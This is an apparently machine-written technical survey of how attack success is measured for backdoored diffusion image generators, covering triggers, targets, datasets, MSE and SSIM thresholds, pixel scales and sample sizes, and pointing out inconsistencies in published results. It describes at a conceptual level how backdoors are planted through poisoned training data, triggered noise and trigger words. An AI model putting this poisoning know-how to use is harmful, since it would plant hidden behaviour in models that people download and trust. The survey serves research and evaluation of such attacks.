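# Measuring attack success in backdoored image generators

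## Backdoored image generators and the datasets used to test them

A backdoored image generator is a model with a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trained or edited into it. It makes ordinary pictures unless the input contains a certain pattern or word, called the trigger. The model then produces the target, which is whatever output the attacker chose beforehand, such as a particular photograph or a cat wherever the user asked for a dog. Backdoors are a practical concern because training a large generator is expensive, so many people download a finished model and adapt it. Someone who tests one with a backdoor, without knowing the trigger, is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

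Researchers build backdoored image generators to learn how little effort an attack takes and whether defences stop it. They often summarise an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered generations that count as showing the target. The ASR depends on the model, the dataset, the trigger, the target and the rule for counting. Many papers use the same few models, datasets, and trigger and target pictures, many of which go back to a single 2022 paper.

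### From noise to picture, with and without a trigger

Most of this research concerns diffusion models, generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, work with an influential early version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Its training runs in the opposite direction to its use. The training program takes a real image x₀ and adds noise to it over many small steps, typically a thousand. The noisy image at step t has a simple formula:

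xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is pure noise, and ᾱₜ is a number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so xₜ is mostly image when t is small and almost entirely noise when t is large. The network takes xₜ and t as input and estimates ε, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. After training, a procedure called the sampler generates an image by starting with pure noise, using the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracting part of that noise, and repeating until a picture remains.

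An unconditional model takes no text, and its only input is the starting noise, so the trigger has to go into that noise. Normally the noise comes from N(0, I), which means that each pixel value is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In BadDiffusion, an attack which Chou and colleagues introduced, triggered generation starts from N(g, I), where g is the trigger image. This shifts each pixel's mean from 0 to the trigger's value at that pixel and leaves the variance at 1. Where the trigger is blank, the mean stays at 0. The sampling loop is unchanged, so testers can check for the backdoor by running the same model and loop from both kinds of noise and comparing the outputs.

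During training, the triggered noise centres on a photograph from the dataset with the trigger stamped over part of it, but in the test it centres on the trigger alone. The backdoor evidently still works with the trigger alone, and published success rates for BadDiffusion are measured that way.

An attacker can also trigger a backdoor in a text-to-image model through the prompt. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) left the starting noise at N(0, I) and appended a trigger word or symbol to the caption. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting had earlier reached a similar result by altering only the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers. Backdoors in generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators that does no step-by-step denoising, came before both.

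### Why a generator needs a rule for success

Research on backdoored generators grew out of research on backdoored classifiers, which label images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs that recognised stop signs correctly unless they carried a special sticker, in which case it labelled them as speed-limit signs. In their scenario, a user pays someone else to train the model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private set of test images is at least a*. The attacker therefore has two goals. The model must reach this accuracy on clean images, and it must label images containing the trigger, such as the sticker, differently from an honestly trained model. In a targeted attack, it must give those images a label chosen by the attacker. The street-sign model met the first condition, losing less than one per cent in accuracy on clean images.

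*Wicked Oddities* (2024) defines the attack success rate for a backdoored classifier as the proportion of triggered test images to which the classifier gives the target label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) counts only test images whose true label is not the backdoor class, because a correct answer on an image already in that class would look like a successful attack. Scoring then only requires checking whether each label matches the target, which makes large comparisons possible. *BackdoorBench* (2024) pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences, at five levels of poisoning and on four datasets, and can score every pair with the same calculation.

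An image generator outputs pixel values rather than a label. Even a 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, which differ somewhat from one run to the next. To measure attack success, researchers therefore need a rule for which images count as successes, and a program must be able to apply it to thousands of images. The rule has to cover unclear cases, such as a hat with a smeared brim when the attacker wanted a hat, or a flawless cat in a scene that omits everything else in the prompt.

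The rule depends on what kind of target the attacker has in mind. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that covers nine attacks, distinguish five kinds:

- a fixed image, the same each time;
- a patch, which the model pastes into a corner or blends over the whole picture;
- an added object, such as a zebra next to the dog that the user requested;
- a replaced object, such as a cat where the prompt said dog;
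- a style, such as black and white.

An attack on an image generator can target a fixed image, an object or a style, whereas an attack on a classifier always targets a wrong label. Researchers mostly compare pixels when the target is a fixed image, but for objects and styles they check the content with an image classifier or a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about pictures). The resulting percentages have the same name but measure largely different things.

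The two goals from the classifier literature carry over to generators under new names. *Utility* is how well the backdoored model does its normal work when no trigger is present. *Specificity* is how reliably it produces the target when the trigger is present. (In medical testing, specificity means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, which is closer to what this literature calls utility.) A model that always produced the target would have perfect specificity but be useless, while a clean model has full utility but no backdoor. In Chou and colleagues' account, the attacker releases the model only if its ordinary images look as good as advertised and the pixel-by-pixel difference between its triggered images and the target falls below a chosen threshold. Lin and colleagues add a third goal, efficiency, which concerns the computing time and the amount of altered data that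 an attack requires.

### CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and a hat

Most tests of unconditional models use CIFAR-10 or CelebA-HQ. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, birds, cats and dogs. CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces at 1024×1024 pixels. Backdoor researchers usually shrink these to 256×256, which is still 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image has.

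CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ have nothing to do with security, but they suited the scenario in BadDiffusion, in which an attacker takes a clean public model, adds a backdoor by further training, and publishes the result. Google had already released a clean model for each dataset through the open-source library *diffusers* (*google/ddpm-cifar10-32* and *google/ddpm-ema-celebahq-256*). Starting from the CIFAR-10 model, Chou and colleagues needed 50 epochs, or passes over the training set, compared with 400 when they trained from scratch. The availability of these two models probably influenced the choice of datasets at least as much as the content of the images did.

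Chou and colleagues averaged their fine-tuning results on CIFAR-10 over three independent runs, but did not do so for CelebA-HQ, whose images are larger. *VillanDiffusion*, also by Chou and colleagues, again left the DDPM on faces out of the threefold repetition, this time citing limited resources. Results on faces are more lifelike, but because of the image size they rest on fewer runs in these two papers.

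For triggers and targets, BadDiffusion used the following set.

| Dataset | Triggers | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | grey box, stop sign | hat, shoe, a corner pattern, the trigger itself in place, the trigger itself moved up and to the left |
| CelebA-HQ | eyeglasses | cat |

The CIFAR-10 experiments combine two triggers with five targets for variety. The face experiments use eyeglasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. Eyeglasses were chosen as a realistic and meaningful trigger because people expect to see them on a face. The cat stands in for the kind of image a real attacker would choose, which a research paper cannot print. The stop sign is used here as a trigger, whereas in *BadNets* it was the object that carried the trigger.

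These settings differ in difficulty and do not all measure the same ability. When the target is the trigger's own pattern in the same place, the starting noise already contains the target, and the model only has to remove the rest. The choice of trigger and target also affects the quality of clean images, which are generated without the trigger. Chou and colleagues found that models with the stop-sign trigger always kept better clean image quality than models with the grey box, most visibly at poison rates (the fraction of training examples that the attacker has altered) of 70 and 90 per cent. At a 50 per cent poison rate, a box target reduced clean image quality much more than the hat target did. They suspect that colourful or complicated targets keep the model from overfitting.

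Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, report a similar result for attack success. With the attack method and the training held constant, some triggers work markedly better than others, and models learn some in fewer epochs. The target seems to matter less. Using their own attack with one per cent of the training examples altered, they report success rates of 93 per cent for the hat, 87 per cent for a cat and 86 per cent for a stop sign. With five per cent altered, the three rates are within a percentage point of each other.

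Later papers reused BadDiffusion's triggers, targets and datasets. *VillanDiffusion* adopted its image triggers and targets, and the same Google model for CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues used the grey box as the trigger in three of their four unconditional attacks, with a cat as the common target. Truong and Le (June 2026) used a fedora as the default target, and the stop sign as the trigger when they ran VillanDiffusion for comparison. They chose CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ because, they say, all earlier studies used them, which makes the comparison fair. Two months later, *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for people who merge several downloaded models into one. It addressed a new question but also used CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ, with targets labelled HAT and CAT and a trigger labelled BOX_14, apparently derived from the grey box.

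Reusing the same images makes sense because changing them would add another difference to explain when comparing a new attack with older ones. But shared images don't guarantee a like-for-like comparison. Two papers can use the same hat and still differ in how much data they alter, how long they train and which outputs they count as a hat. The cat image, first used as a target for a face model, is now also used with CIFAR-10, where cats are one of the ten classes. A CIFAR-10 model already learns to generate cats and only has to learn this particular one, while a face model has to learn to generate something unlike its training data. The tasks therefore differ even though the target is the same, but it is hard to say without a direct test whether the attack is easier on CIFAR-10.

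### One picture from outside the data

The dataset and the target serve different purposes in these experiments. The dataset defines what counts as normal output. To measure utility, Chou and colleagues generate 10,000 images without the trigger and compare their statistics with those of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A cautious user in their scenario would run a similar check before accepting a downloaded model, and a backdoored model would pass if it still generated plausible images of trucks and frogs.

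The target usually comes from outside the training data. Truong and Le illustrate this with a diagram of the images a model can produce. Before the attack, the target lies outside that region. Ordinary noise produces ordinary images, and noise with an arbitrary trigger, such as a stop sign, tends to produce malformed images that resemble neither the training data nor the target. The attack expands the region to include the target, and triggered noise then consistently produces it.

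This gives the measurement a useful baseline. If a clean model practically never produces the hat, a success rate of 40 per cent can be attributed to the backdoor. The baseline is weaker for attacks that tailor the trigger to the model. TooBad, for example, selects its trigger so that the *clean* model's output is already near the target. For such triggers, it would be worth applying the same success rule to the clean model, because its output may already be close enough to count as a success.

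In the notation of *VillanDiffusion*, the model normally maps noise to the distribution of the training data, which is as varied as the data are. When the trigger is present, it maps noise to N(x₀′, 0), where x₀′ is the target image. This is a normal distribution with zero variance, so every triggered start should produce the same image, whatever the random part of the noise. The model has to recognise the trigger through fresh noise each time, which is difficult, but the task is otherwise narrow. The model never has to compose an image, and it learns the hat only as one arrangement of pixels.

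In an attack of this type, the model memorises a picture and reproduces it when given a cue. Success is comparatively easy to measure because the output can be checked against a reference image. A rate of 99 per cent on the hat shows that the model reproduces this hat on demand, but it is not evidence that the same method could make a model put hats on people or add a logo to scenes it has never seen.

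Some attacks on unconditional models allow broader targets. TrojDiff, published around the same time as BadDiffusion, allows three types of target, according to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026): a category, a particular instance, and an image from outside the training distribution. When the target is a category, any image in that class counts as a success. Memorising one picture would then be a poor result, and comparing outputs pixel by pixel with one reference image would miss most of the successes.

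### Test beds for text-to-image models

Because text-to-image generators take prompts, an experiment on one needs captioned images to implant the backdoor and prompts to test it afterwards. The images and prompts can come from different sources. Most of the studies use some version of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, and four datasets appear repeatedly across the studies.

| Dataset | Contents | What it supplies |
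|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+ | images with English captions and a predicted aesthetic score of at least 5 | training pairs for implanting the backdoor |
| MS-COCO, 2014 validation part | about 41,000 captioned images of common objects in context | prompts for testing |
| CelebA-HQ-Dialog | 30,000 celebrity faces with written descriptions | training pairs and test captions |
| Pokemon Caption | 833 captioned images | training pairs and test captions, on a small scale |

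Lin and colleagues use separate datasets for training and testing in most of their text-to-image attacks. They implant backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a random sample of 40,000 LAION pairs and evaluate with 10,000 pairs from MS-COCO. Both samples come from Zhai and colleagues, who had used them for the attack BadT2I. Because the test prompts come from a different source than the training captions, a backdoor that works only on captions like those in its training data would score poorly. MS-COCO captions are also fairly demanding. An earlier attack, BiBadDiff, was tested on prompts of the form "A photo of a" plus a class name, and Lin and colleagues consider fuller descriptions closer to practice.

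In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues split each dataset, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1-4 on nine tenths of the captions and testing specificity on the remaining tenth, which is about 83 captions for the Pokemon set. The trigger in this experiment is in the text, but the target is again a fixed picture (a cat for Pokemon), so what the model has to memorise is as simple as before.

Their results also show that the caption dataset can influence the outcome as strongly as the attack does. For each of ten triggers, they calculated how much adding it to a caption changes the text encoder's output. The word "anonymous" changes the output considerably when it follows a description of a face but little when it follows a Pokemon caption, and it worked well as a trigger on the faces and badly on the Pokemon. Chou and colleagues explain that they kept the text encoder frozen, so if its output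 is nearly the same with and without the trigger, the diffusion model can't tell the two prompts apart and produces the target about equally often for both. A success rate for "anonymous" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the dataset is reported with it.

Some attacks use no training data. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes one, EvilEdit, which directly rewrites a small number of the model's parameters. For such attacks, the dataset is used only for evaluation, and there is no fraction of altered examples to report.

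The models under test have also begun to change. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 3, which processes each prompt with three text encoders, while VillanDiffusion's model had one. Experimenters therefore have to specify which encoders the attacker altered, and the paper reports image quality for each encoder alone, each pair and all three together. Its targets also go beyond a fixed picture. Some of its attacks swap an object or a style, and one redirects the whole prompt. Another changes an action, and therefore how the things in the picture relate to one another, so there is no single reference image for its target.

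## Measuring success against one fixed target image

When every triggered image should be the same picture, such as a particular hat, a program can compare each output with that target pixel by pixel. Researchers do this with mean squared error (MSE) and structural similarity (SSIM). Some then set a limit on how far an image may differ from the target and report the share of images within that limit as the success rate. The rate depends on that limit, on the scale of the pixel values and on what the failed images look like.

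### Two ways to compare an output with the target

MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. For a target y and a generated image ŷ with n values each,

MSE(y, ŷ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

An MSE of 0 means the images are identical. The square root of the MSE gives a typical error per pixel value, which is easier to picture. If values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

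SSIM comes from a 2004 paper by Wang, Bovik and colleagues, *Image Quality Assessment*. It compares the images one small window at a time. If the target has mean brightness μ and variance σ² within a window, the generated image has mean m and variance s², and the two have covariance c, then

SSIM = (2μm + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(μ² + m² + C₁)(σ² + s² + C₂)]

The constants prevent division by zero. They are usually C₁ = (0.01·L)² and C₂ = (0.03·L)², where L is the width of the pixel range. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, unrelated ones score near 0, and negative scores are possible.

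Two outputs can have the same MSE against the target but different SSIM scores. Suppose that a window of the target has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01, and so does adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. SSIM is about 0.98 for the brighter copy and about 0.68 for the noisy one, because only the noise disturbs the pattern.

### From an average error to a success rate

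In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues generated 10,000 images from triggered noise and reported their average MSE. They also computed SSIM, which followed the same trend. The paper gives no success rate because the attacker's threshold for releasing the model does not classify individual images as successes or failures.

The per-image rule came with VillanDiffusion. Chou and colleagues gave each triggered image a 1 if its MSE was below a threshold φ and a 0 otherwise, which they wrote as 1(MSE(y, ŷ) < φ). They called this metric the "MSE threshold". Its average over N images is a success rate:

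ASR = (1/N) · Σⱼ 1(MSE(y, ŷⱼ) < φ)

They used the metric for their text-to-image backdoors and for a score-based model, a relative of the DDPM that handles noise on a different schedule. They reported a 70 per cent attack success rate for the score-based model. For most of their other experiments, they plotted average MSE and judged from the curves whether an attack had worked. They give no value for φ in either the definition or the account of the experiments.

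Later papers put the attack success rate (ASR) first. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack whose trigger is faint noise rather than a visible object. It defines ASR as the percentage of target images generated from triggered noise, but doesn't specify how close to the target an image has to be. Truong and Le count outputs of TooBad that match the target "with low distance" and refer readers to an appendix for the criteria, but the preprint has no appendix after its references. Both attacks build on VillanDiffusion's training method and may also use its success rule and its φ, but neither paper states this in its definition.

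Without φ, nobody can recompute these rates from the images alone.

### Two models with the same average

An average MSE can hide very different behaviour. In the BadDiffusion experiments, a model with no backdoor has an average MSE of 0.241 against the hat, which is a reasonable figure for a complete miss. Consider three imaginary backdoored models:

- Model A produces a near-perfect hat 90 per cent of the time and a complete miss otherwise.
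- Model B always produces the same blurred hat, with an MSE of 0.0241.
- Model C produces hats of varying quality, with MSEs spread evenly between 0 and 0.0482.

All three have an average MSE of about 0.024. Their success rates depend on φ:

| φ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 100% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
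| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model A's success rate stays at 90 per cent over a wide range of φ, because its images are either almost exact or completely wrong. Model B's rate jumps from 0 to 100 per cent as φ passes 0.0241. Model C's rate depends almost entirely on the choice of φ. At φ = 0.25 the rule no longer works, because a typical output of a model without a backdoor would also pass.

Real fixed-target attacks, once well trained, seem to behave mostly like Model A. With the grey-box trigger and a 20 per cent poison rate, BadDiffusion's average MSE on the hat is 0.0000119. This is a typical error of less than one brightness step, so almost any sensible φ would give a success rate near 100 per cent.

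At low poison rates the results are less clear. If every output is either an exact copy of the target or a complete miss, the share of copies is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average MSE to that of an unpoisoned model. The next table applies this formula to Chou and colleagues' results for the grey-box trigger at a 5 per cent poison rate. The fourth column is calculated from their figures.

| Target | MSE, unpoisoned model | MSE, 5% poisoned | Implied share of copies | Reported SSIM |
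|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box in place | 0.121 | 0.0619 | 49% | 0.42 |
| Box moved | 0.121 | 0.0511 | 58% | 0.51 |
| Corner pattern | 0.106 | 0.0532 | 50% | 0.42 |
| Shoe | 0.338 | 0.102 | 70% | 0.63 |
| Hat | 0.241 | 0.158 | 34% | 0.31 |

If copies score 1 on SSIM and misses score 0, the average SSIM should equal the share of copies, and the values in the last two columns are close. Chou and colleagues concluded that a 5 per cent poison rate is enough for an effective backdoor in most settings. If the average SSIM is read as the share of copies, however, the attack fails on between a third and two thirds of attempts. Reporting a success rate would have made this obvious.

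However, the agreement between the columns is not proof. With the stop sign as trigger, the hat has an average MSE of 0.0799 and an SSIM of 0.652 at the same poison rate. A model that produced the hat correctly two thirds of the time would have roughly these scores. A model that always produced the hat at about two fifths of its proper brightness would too, with the same MSE and an SSIM between 0.52 and 0.72. Telling these two models apart requires the scores of individual images.

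Later results suggest that partial copies do occur. When Han and colleagues compared their trigger with an older kind of faint-noise trigger, the older one had an ASR of 43.75 per cent and an average SSIM of 0.619. Even if every success scored a perfect 1, the failures must have averaged at least 0.32. Truong and Le tested VillanDiffusion at a 5 per cent poison rate and found an ASR of 38 per cent and an SSIM of 0.536, for which the same calculation gives at least 0.25. Some rejected images must therefore have resembled the target, and a looser rule might have accepted them.

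### How large could φ be?

A sensible φ has to be lower than the average MSE between an unpoisoned model's images and the target. That average ranges from 0.106 for the corner pattern to 0.338 for the shoe, so the same φ is stricter for some targets than for others. A φ of 0.15 would be well below the average for the shoe, but for the corner pattern it would count a typical image from an unpoisoned model as a successful attack. Anyone who uses one φ for several targets needs to check it against each of them.

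A published pair of ASR and average MSE also reveals something about a hidden φ. Every failed image has an MSE of at least φ. The failures alone therefore contribute at least (1 − ASR) · φ to the average, which gives

φ ≤ average MSE / (1 − ASR)

The tightest limit on φ in Truong and Le's results comes from their cat target at a 1 per cent poison rate, where the ASR is 0.87 and the MSE is 0.0083. Dividing the MSE by 0.13, the share of images that failed, gives at most about 0.067 after allowing for rounding. If their distance is MSE and they used one φ throughout, φ was no higher than 0.067. This rules out values that would count an unrelated image as a hat, but it still leaves a wide range, since an MSE of 0.067 means a typical error of 66 brightness steps.

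The same calculation for Han and colleagues' older trigger gives only φ ≤ 0.164. The published averages are compatible with the two papers using the same threshold or very different ones.

Most of this uncertainty would disappear if papers reported φ and the success rate at two or three other values of φ. A rate that stays at 90 per cent as φ goes from 0.001 to 0.05 reflects the attack itself, while one that moves from 20 to 100 per cent over that range mainly reflects the choice of threshold.

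### The scale of the pixel values

A value of φ also means little without the pixel scale. Image files are usually converted to values between 0 and 1 for display, while diffusion models commonly work with values between −1 and 1. The conversion is x′ = 2x − 1. When two pixel values are converted, the −1 cancels out of their difference and the factor of 2 remains:

(y′ − ŷ′)² = (2y − 2ŷ)² = 4 · (y − ŷ)²

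Every MSE is therefore four times as large on the second scale. A φ of 0.03 on values between −1 and 1 is equivalent to 0.0075 on values between 0 and 1. Model B's blurred hat, which passed on the first scale, now has an MSE of 0.096 and fails, so the model's success rate falls from 100 per cent to zero although the images are the same. Model C falls from 62 to 16 per cent, while Model A stays at 90.

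The BadDiffusion paper uses two pixel scales. It clips images to [0, 1] for display and to [−1, 1] at each step when testing a defence. Its MSE figures appear to use the first scale, but readers have to infer this.

SSIM also changes when pixel values are rescaled from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], and it only makes sense on a scale without negative values. Doubling the values makes no difference if L doubles as well, but subtracting 1 does. For example, two flat grey windows with brightness 0.45 and 0.55 have an SSIM of about 0.98 on the first scale. On the second, their values become −0.1 and 0.1, the product of the means is negative, and the SSIM is about −0.96.

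The scale also limits the MSE to a maximum of 1 for values between 0 and 1, and 4 for values between −1 and 1. In one table, Chou and colleagues report an MSE of 14.3 against the hat for an unpoisoned model, which is impossible on either scale. The image-quality score (FID) in the same column is 14.31, so someone probably copied the FID into the MSE row. Elsewhere in the table, one poison rate has an MSE of 0.00108 and an SSIM of 0.283, while the next has an MSE of 0.109 and an SSIM of 0.282. The first MSE is presumably 0.108 with the wrong exponent.

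### An MSE that is too large for its success rate

A similar check raises doubts about part of Truong and Le's comparison on score-based models. They trained VillanDiffusion, UIBDiffusion and TooBad on CIFAR-10 at several poison rates and reported ASR and average MSE. If the successes have an MSE near zero, dividing the average MSE by the failure rate gives the average MSE of the failures, shown in the last column below.

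| Attack | Poison rate | ASR | MSE | Implied MSE of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 50% | 0.70 | 0.428 | 1.43 |
| VillanDiffusion | 70% | 0.72 | 0.382 | 1.36 |
| UIBDiffusion | 50% | 0.65 | 0.412 | 1.18 |
| UIBDiffusion | 70% | 0.69 | 0.392 | 1.26 |
| TooBad | 25% | 0.69 | 0.392 | 1.26 |
| TooBad | 30% | 0.84 | 0.041 | 0.26 |
| TooBad | 35% | 0.87 | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| TooBad | 40% | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

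The first five values are above 1, the maximum MSE for pixels between 0 and 1. Even if every success were imperfect, with an MSE of 0.067 (the highest φ compatible with the paper's other results), VillanDiffusion's failures at a 50 per cent poison rate would have to average 1.27, which is still above the maximum. The last three values look normal, since they are close to the 0.241 of an unpoisoned model on the hat.

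A different pixel scale could explain the high values, but only if TooBad's own results changed scale between 25 and 30 per cent, where its MSE falls from 0.392 to 0.041 while its ASR rises only from 0.69 to 0.84. An MSE of 1.43 is possible on a scale from −1 to 1 and corresponds to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another possible explanation is a missing zero. If 0.428 should read 0.0428, the failed images would have an average MSE of 0.14, which is believable. But the same correction would give TooBad an MSE of 0.0392 at 25 per cent, slightly better than at 30 per cent despite a much lower success rate. Alternatively, the program may not have clipped failed images to the valid range before computing MSE, in which case the MSE has no maximum, but that would not explain why the problem stops at 30 per cent. UIBDiffusion at 70 per cent and TooBad at 25 per cent have the same pair of figures,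 0.69 and 0.392, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The success rates may be correct, since VillanDiffusion's 0.72 is close to the 70 per cent that Chou and colleagues reported for a score-based model. But the MSE column can't confirm them, and Truong and Le's claim that TooBad matches the older attacks at half their poison rate depends on these rows.

### Black images

A failed attack may output a black square. Truong and Le report that VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion produced only black images with arbitrary artefacts on CIFAR-10 at poison rates below 5 per cent. They say these images had abnormally low MSE and high SSIM, so they replaced the scores with an "X". If so, the averages would have made a failed attack look successful.

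Under these formulas, a black output scores well only against a mostly black target. A black image has m = 0, s² = 0 and c = 0. In a window where the target has uniform brightness b, the black image's MSE is b² and its SSIM is C₁ / (b² + C₁). With C₁ = 0.0001, the SSIM is almost zero unless b is also close to zero. If four fifths of the target were black, the SSIM would be about 0.8 and the MSE would be small.

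The hat in these experiments does not seem to be that kind of target. For unpoisoned models, Han and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.00038, and Chou and colleagues report 0.00005 with the hat as the target. These outputs are probably black too. For the corner pattern, Chou and colleagues report an MSE of 0.106. If the pattern were a uniform grey, the formula for a black image would give an SSIM of 0.00094, close to the reported 0.00099. For the stop sign target, placed in the same position as the trigger, the formula gives 0.00068, which matches the reported value. The MSEs for the corner pattern, the shoe and the hat are also identical for both triggers, as expected if the outputs were plain black in both cases.

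Two further pieces of evidence suggest that black outputs occur in this setting. Chou and colleagues warn that clipping the final output to [0, 1] can leave black areas, because all values below zero become black. They also tried to recover the target from a backdoored model by perturbing its parameters, and found that the recovered image could collapse to black. Several of those attempts ended with an MSE of exactly 0.106, the unpoisoned model's score on the corner pattern.

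Black images thus appear to score badly on SSIM here, and their MSE isn't unusually low. When Chou and colleagues clipped the unpoisoned model's images at every step, the outputs were closer to the corner pattern than the apparently black ones. MSE fell from 0.106 to 0.079, and SSIM rose from 0.001 to 0.072.

Truong and Le's own results also suggest this. At a 5 per cent poison rate, their test of UIBDiffusion gave an ASR of 0.16, an MSE of 0.187 and an SSIM of 0.172. If the successes were near-perfect, the failures had an average MSE of about 0.22 and an SSIM of about 0.01, which are ordinary scores for images that miss the target completely.

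The models at lower poison rates could have failed differently. The artefacts in their outputs may have resembled the hat, or the program may have prepared the images in another way. Printing the scores behind each "X", with a warning, would have been better because readers could then answer this question. The claim matters less for the success rates, because a black image has an MSE of about 0.24 against the hat and fails any threshold below that. An average MSE or SSIM needs more care, and readers can compare it with the score of a plain black image against the same target.

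### A measure without a success rule

*VagueGAN* (2025), an attack on image-generation pipelines, reports no success rate of this kind, so the question of φ does not arise. Its evidence is a difference of 0.0236 in the intensity of an image patch. That is about six brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about three if they run from −1 to 1.

A difference of this kind can show that the attack shifts the output in the expected place and direction, but only if the experimenters know how much the same patch varies between two batches of ordinary images. It cannot show how often the attack works, because the same average could result if every image were brighter by 0.0236, which few people would notice, or if one image in ten were brighter by 0.236 and the rest were unchanged. To calculate a success rate, the experimenters would have to decide how large a change in a single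 image counts as the target, then count the images that reach it.

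## How sample counts and sampling settings change the rate

A published attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate based on counting successes among a limited number of triggered images from one or a few backdoored models. New images from the same model would give a slightly different count because each starts from fresh noise. Retraining with a different random seed would give a different model, whose true success rate could be higher or lower. Generating more images makes the estimate for each model more precise, but measuring how much the attack varies between models requires training more of them.

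Suppose that the experimenters train R models and generate N images from each. If the models' true success rates average p and have a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the reported rate is approximately

τ²/R + p(1 − p)/(R · N)

Suppose the mean attack success rate is p = 0.6 and its standard deviation between models is τ = 0.1. With three models and 10,000 images each, differences between models contribute a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, and the choice of images contributes 0.3. With one model and 16 images, these contributions are 10 and 12 points.

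### How many images and how many models

The table shows both counts for four attacks with fixed-image targets. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Attack | Triggered images | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 10,000 | 3, but not for CelebA-HQ or training from scratch |
| VillanDiffusion | 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | 3, but not for the DDPM on CelebA-HQ, latent diffusion models or score-based models |
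| UIBDiffusion | — | — |
| TooBad | — | 3 |

A run presumably means training a new model, since the exceptions to repeated runs all concern particular kinds of training or model. Chou and colleagues therefore reported the 70 per cent rate for VillanDiffusion on a score-based model without repeating the run. They did repeat runs for their text-to-image tests, but some of those tests used few captions. With one image for each of the roughly 83 Pokemon test captions, a rate near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points either way. For the roughly 3,000 captions in the face test, the margin is about 2 points.

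Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. If three models succeed 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, the usual 95 per cent interval for the average over all possible retrainings is 35 to 85 per cent. Chou and colleagues report the averages for BadDiffusion but not the results of individual runs, so readers can't calculate such an interval.

The paper's appendix contains some indirect evidence of how much the models vary. Two tables give results for the hat with the grey-box trigger, a 5 per cent poison rate and 50 epochs. The average MSE is 0.158 in one table and 0.0735 in the other, and the SSIM is 0.312 and 0.675 respectively. If every image is either a copy of the target or a complete miss, the attack succeeded about 34 per cent of the time in the first table and 70 per cent in the second. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point, so it can't explain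 this gap. Either retraining made a large difference or the two experiments differed in some way that the paper doesn't mention.

Another experiment varied the trigger size, apparently at the same poison rate. The next table gives success rates for the stop-sign trigger, calculated from the MSEs in the same way.

| Target | 18×18 pixels | 14×14 | 11×11 | 8×8 | 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe | 59% | 50% | 67% | 87% | 39% |
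| Hat | 59% | 66% | 36% | 38% | 31% |

The implied success rates vary widely across stop-sign sizes, although Chou and colleagues concluded that the MSE stays stable however small the sign is. Shrinking the trigger from 14 to 8 pixels raises the rate for the shoe by 37 points and lowers it for the hat by 28. Trigger size alone is unlikely to do both, and differences between training runs seem a more plausible explanation. If so, retraining the models could erase a gap of 20 or 30 points between two attacks at this poison rate.

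### Seven out of sixteen

Han and colleagues report that, at a 5 per cent poison rate, UIBDiffusion had a success rate of 100 per cent and VillanDiffusion 56 per cent. When they replaced their trigger with an older kind of faint noise, the success rate was 43.75 per cent.

The last figure is exactly 7/16. A sample of 16, 32, 64 or 10,000 images can produce it, but a sample of 100 or 1,000 cannot. With 10,000 images, only 17 of the 10,001 possible counts are exact sixteenths, so getting one would be quite a coincidence. The 56 per cent is close to 9/16, or 56.25 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because about one in six whole percentages is a rounded sixteenth. The other success rates in the main text are all 0 or 100 per cent, which any sample size can produce. The table that the paper labels as an ASR comparison consists of small grids of generated images, and the percentages may come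 from counting such a grid, though none of this proves that the sample was 16 images.

If it was, the rates are imprecise even before anyone considers retraining. An exact binomial interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. For 16 successes out of 16, the lower limit is the rate p at which such a perfect result would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

p¹⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/16) ≈ 0.79

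| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 16 | 43.75% | 20% to 70% |
| 9 of 16 | 56.25% | 30% to 80% |
| 16 of 16 | 100% | 79% to 100% |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 99% | 98.8% to 99.2% |

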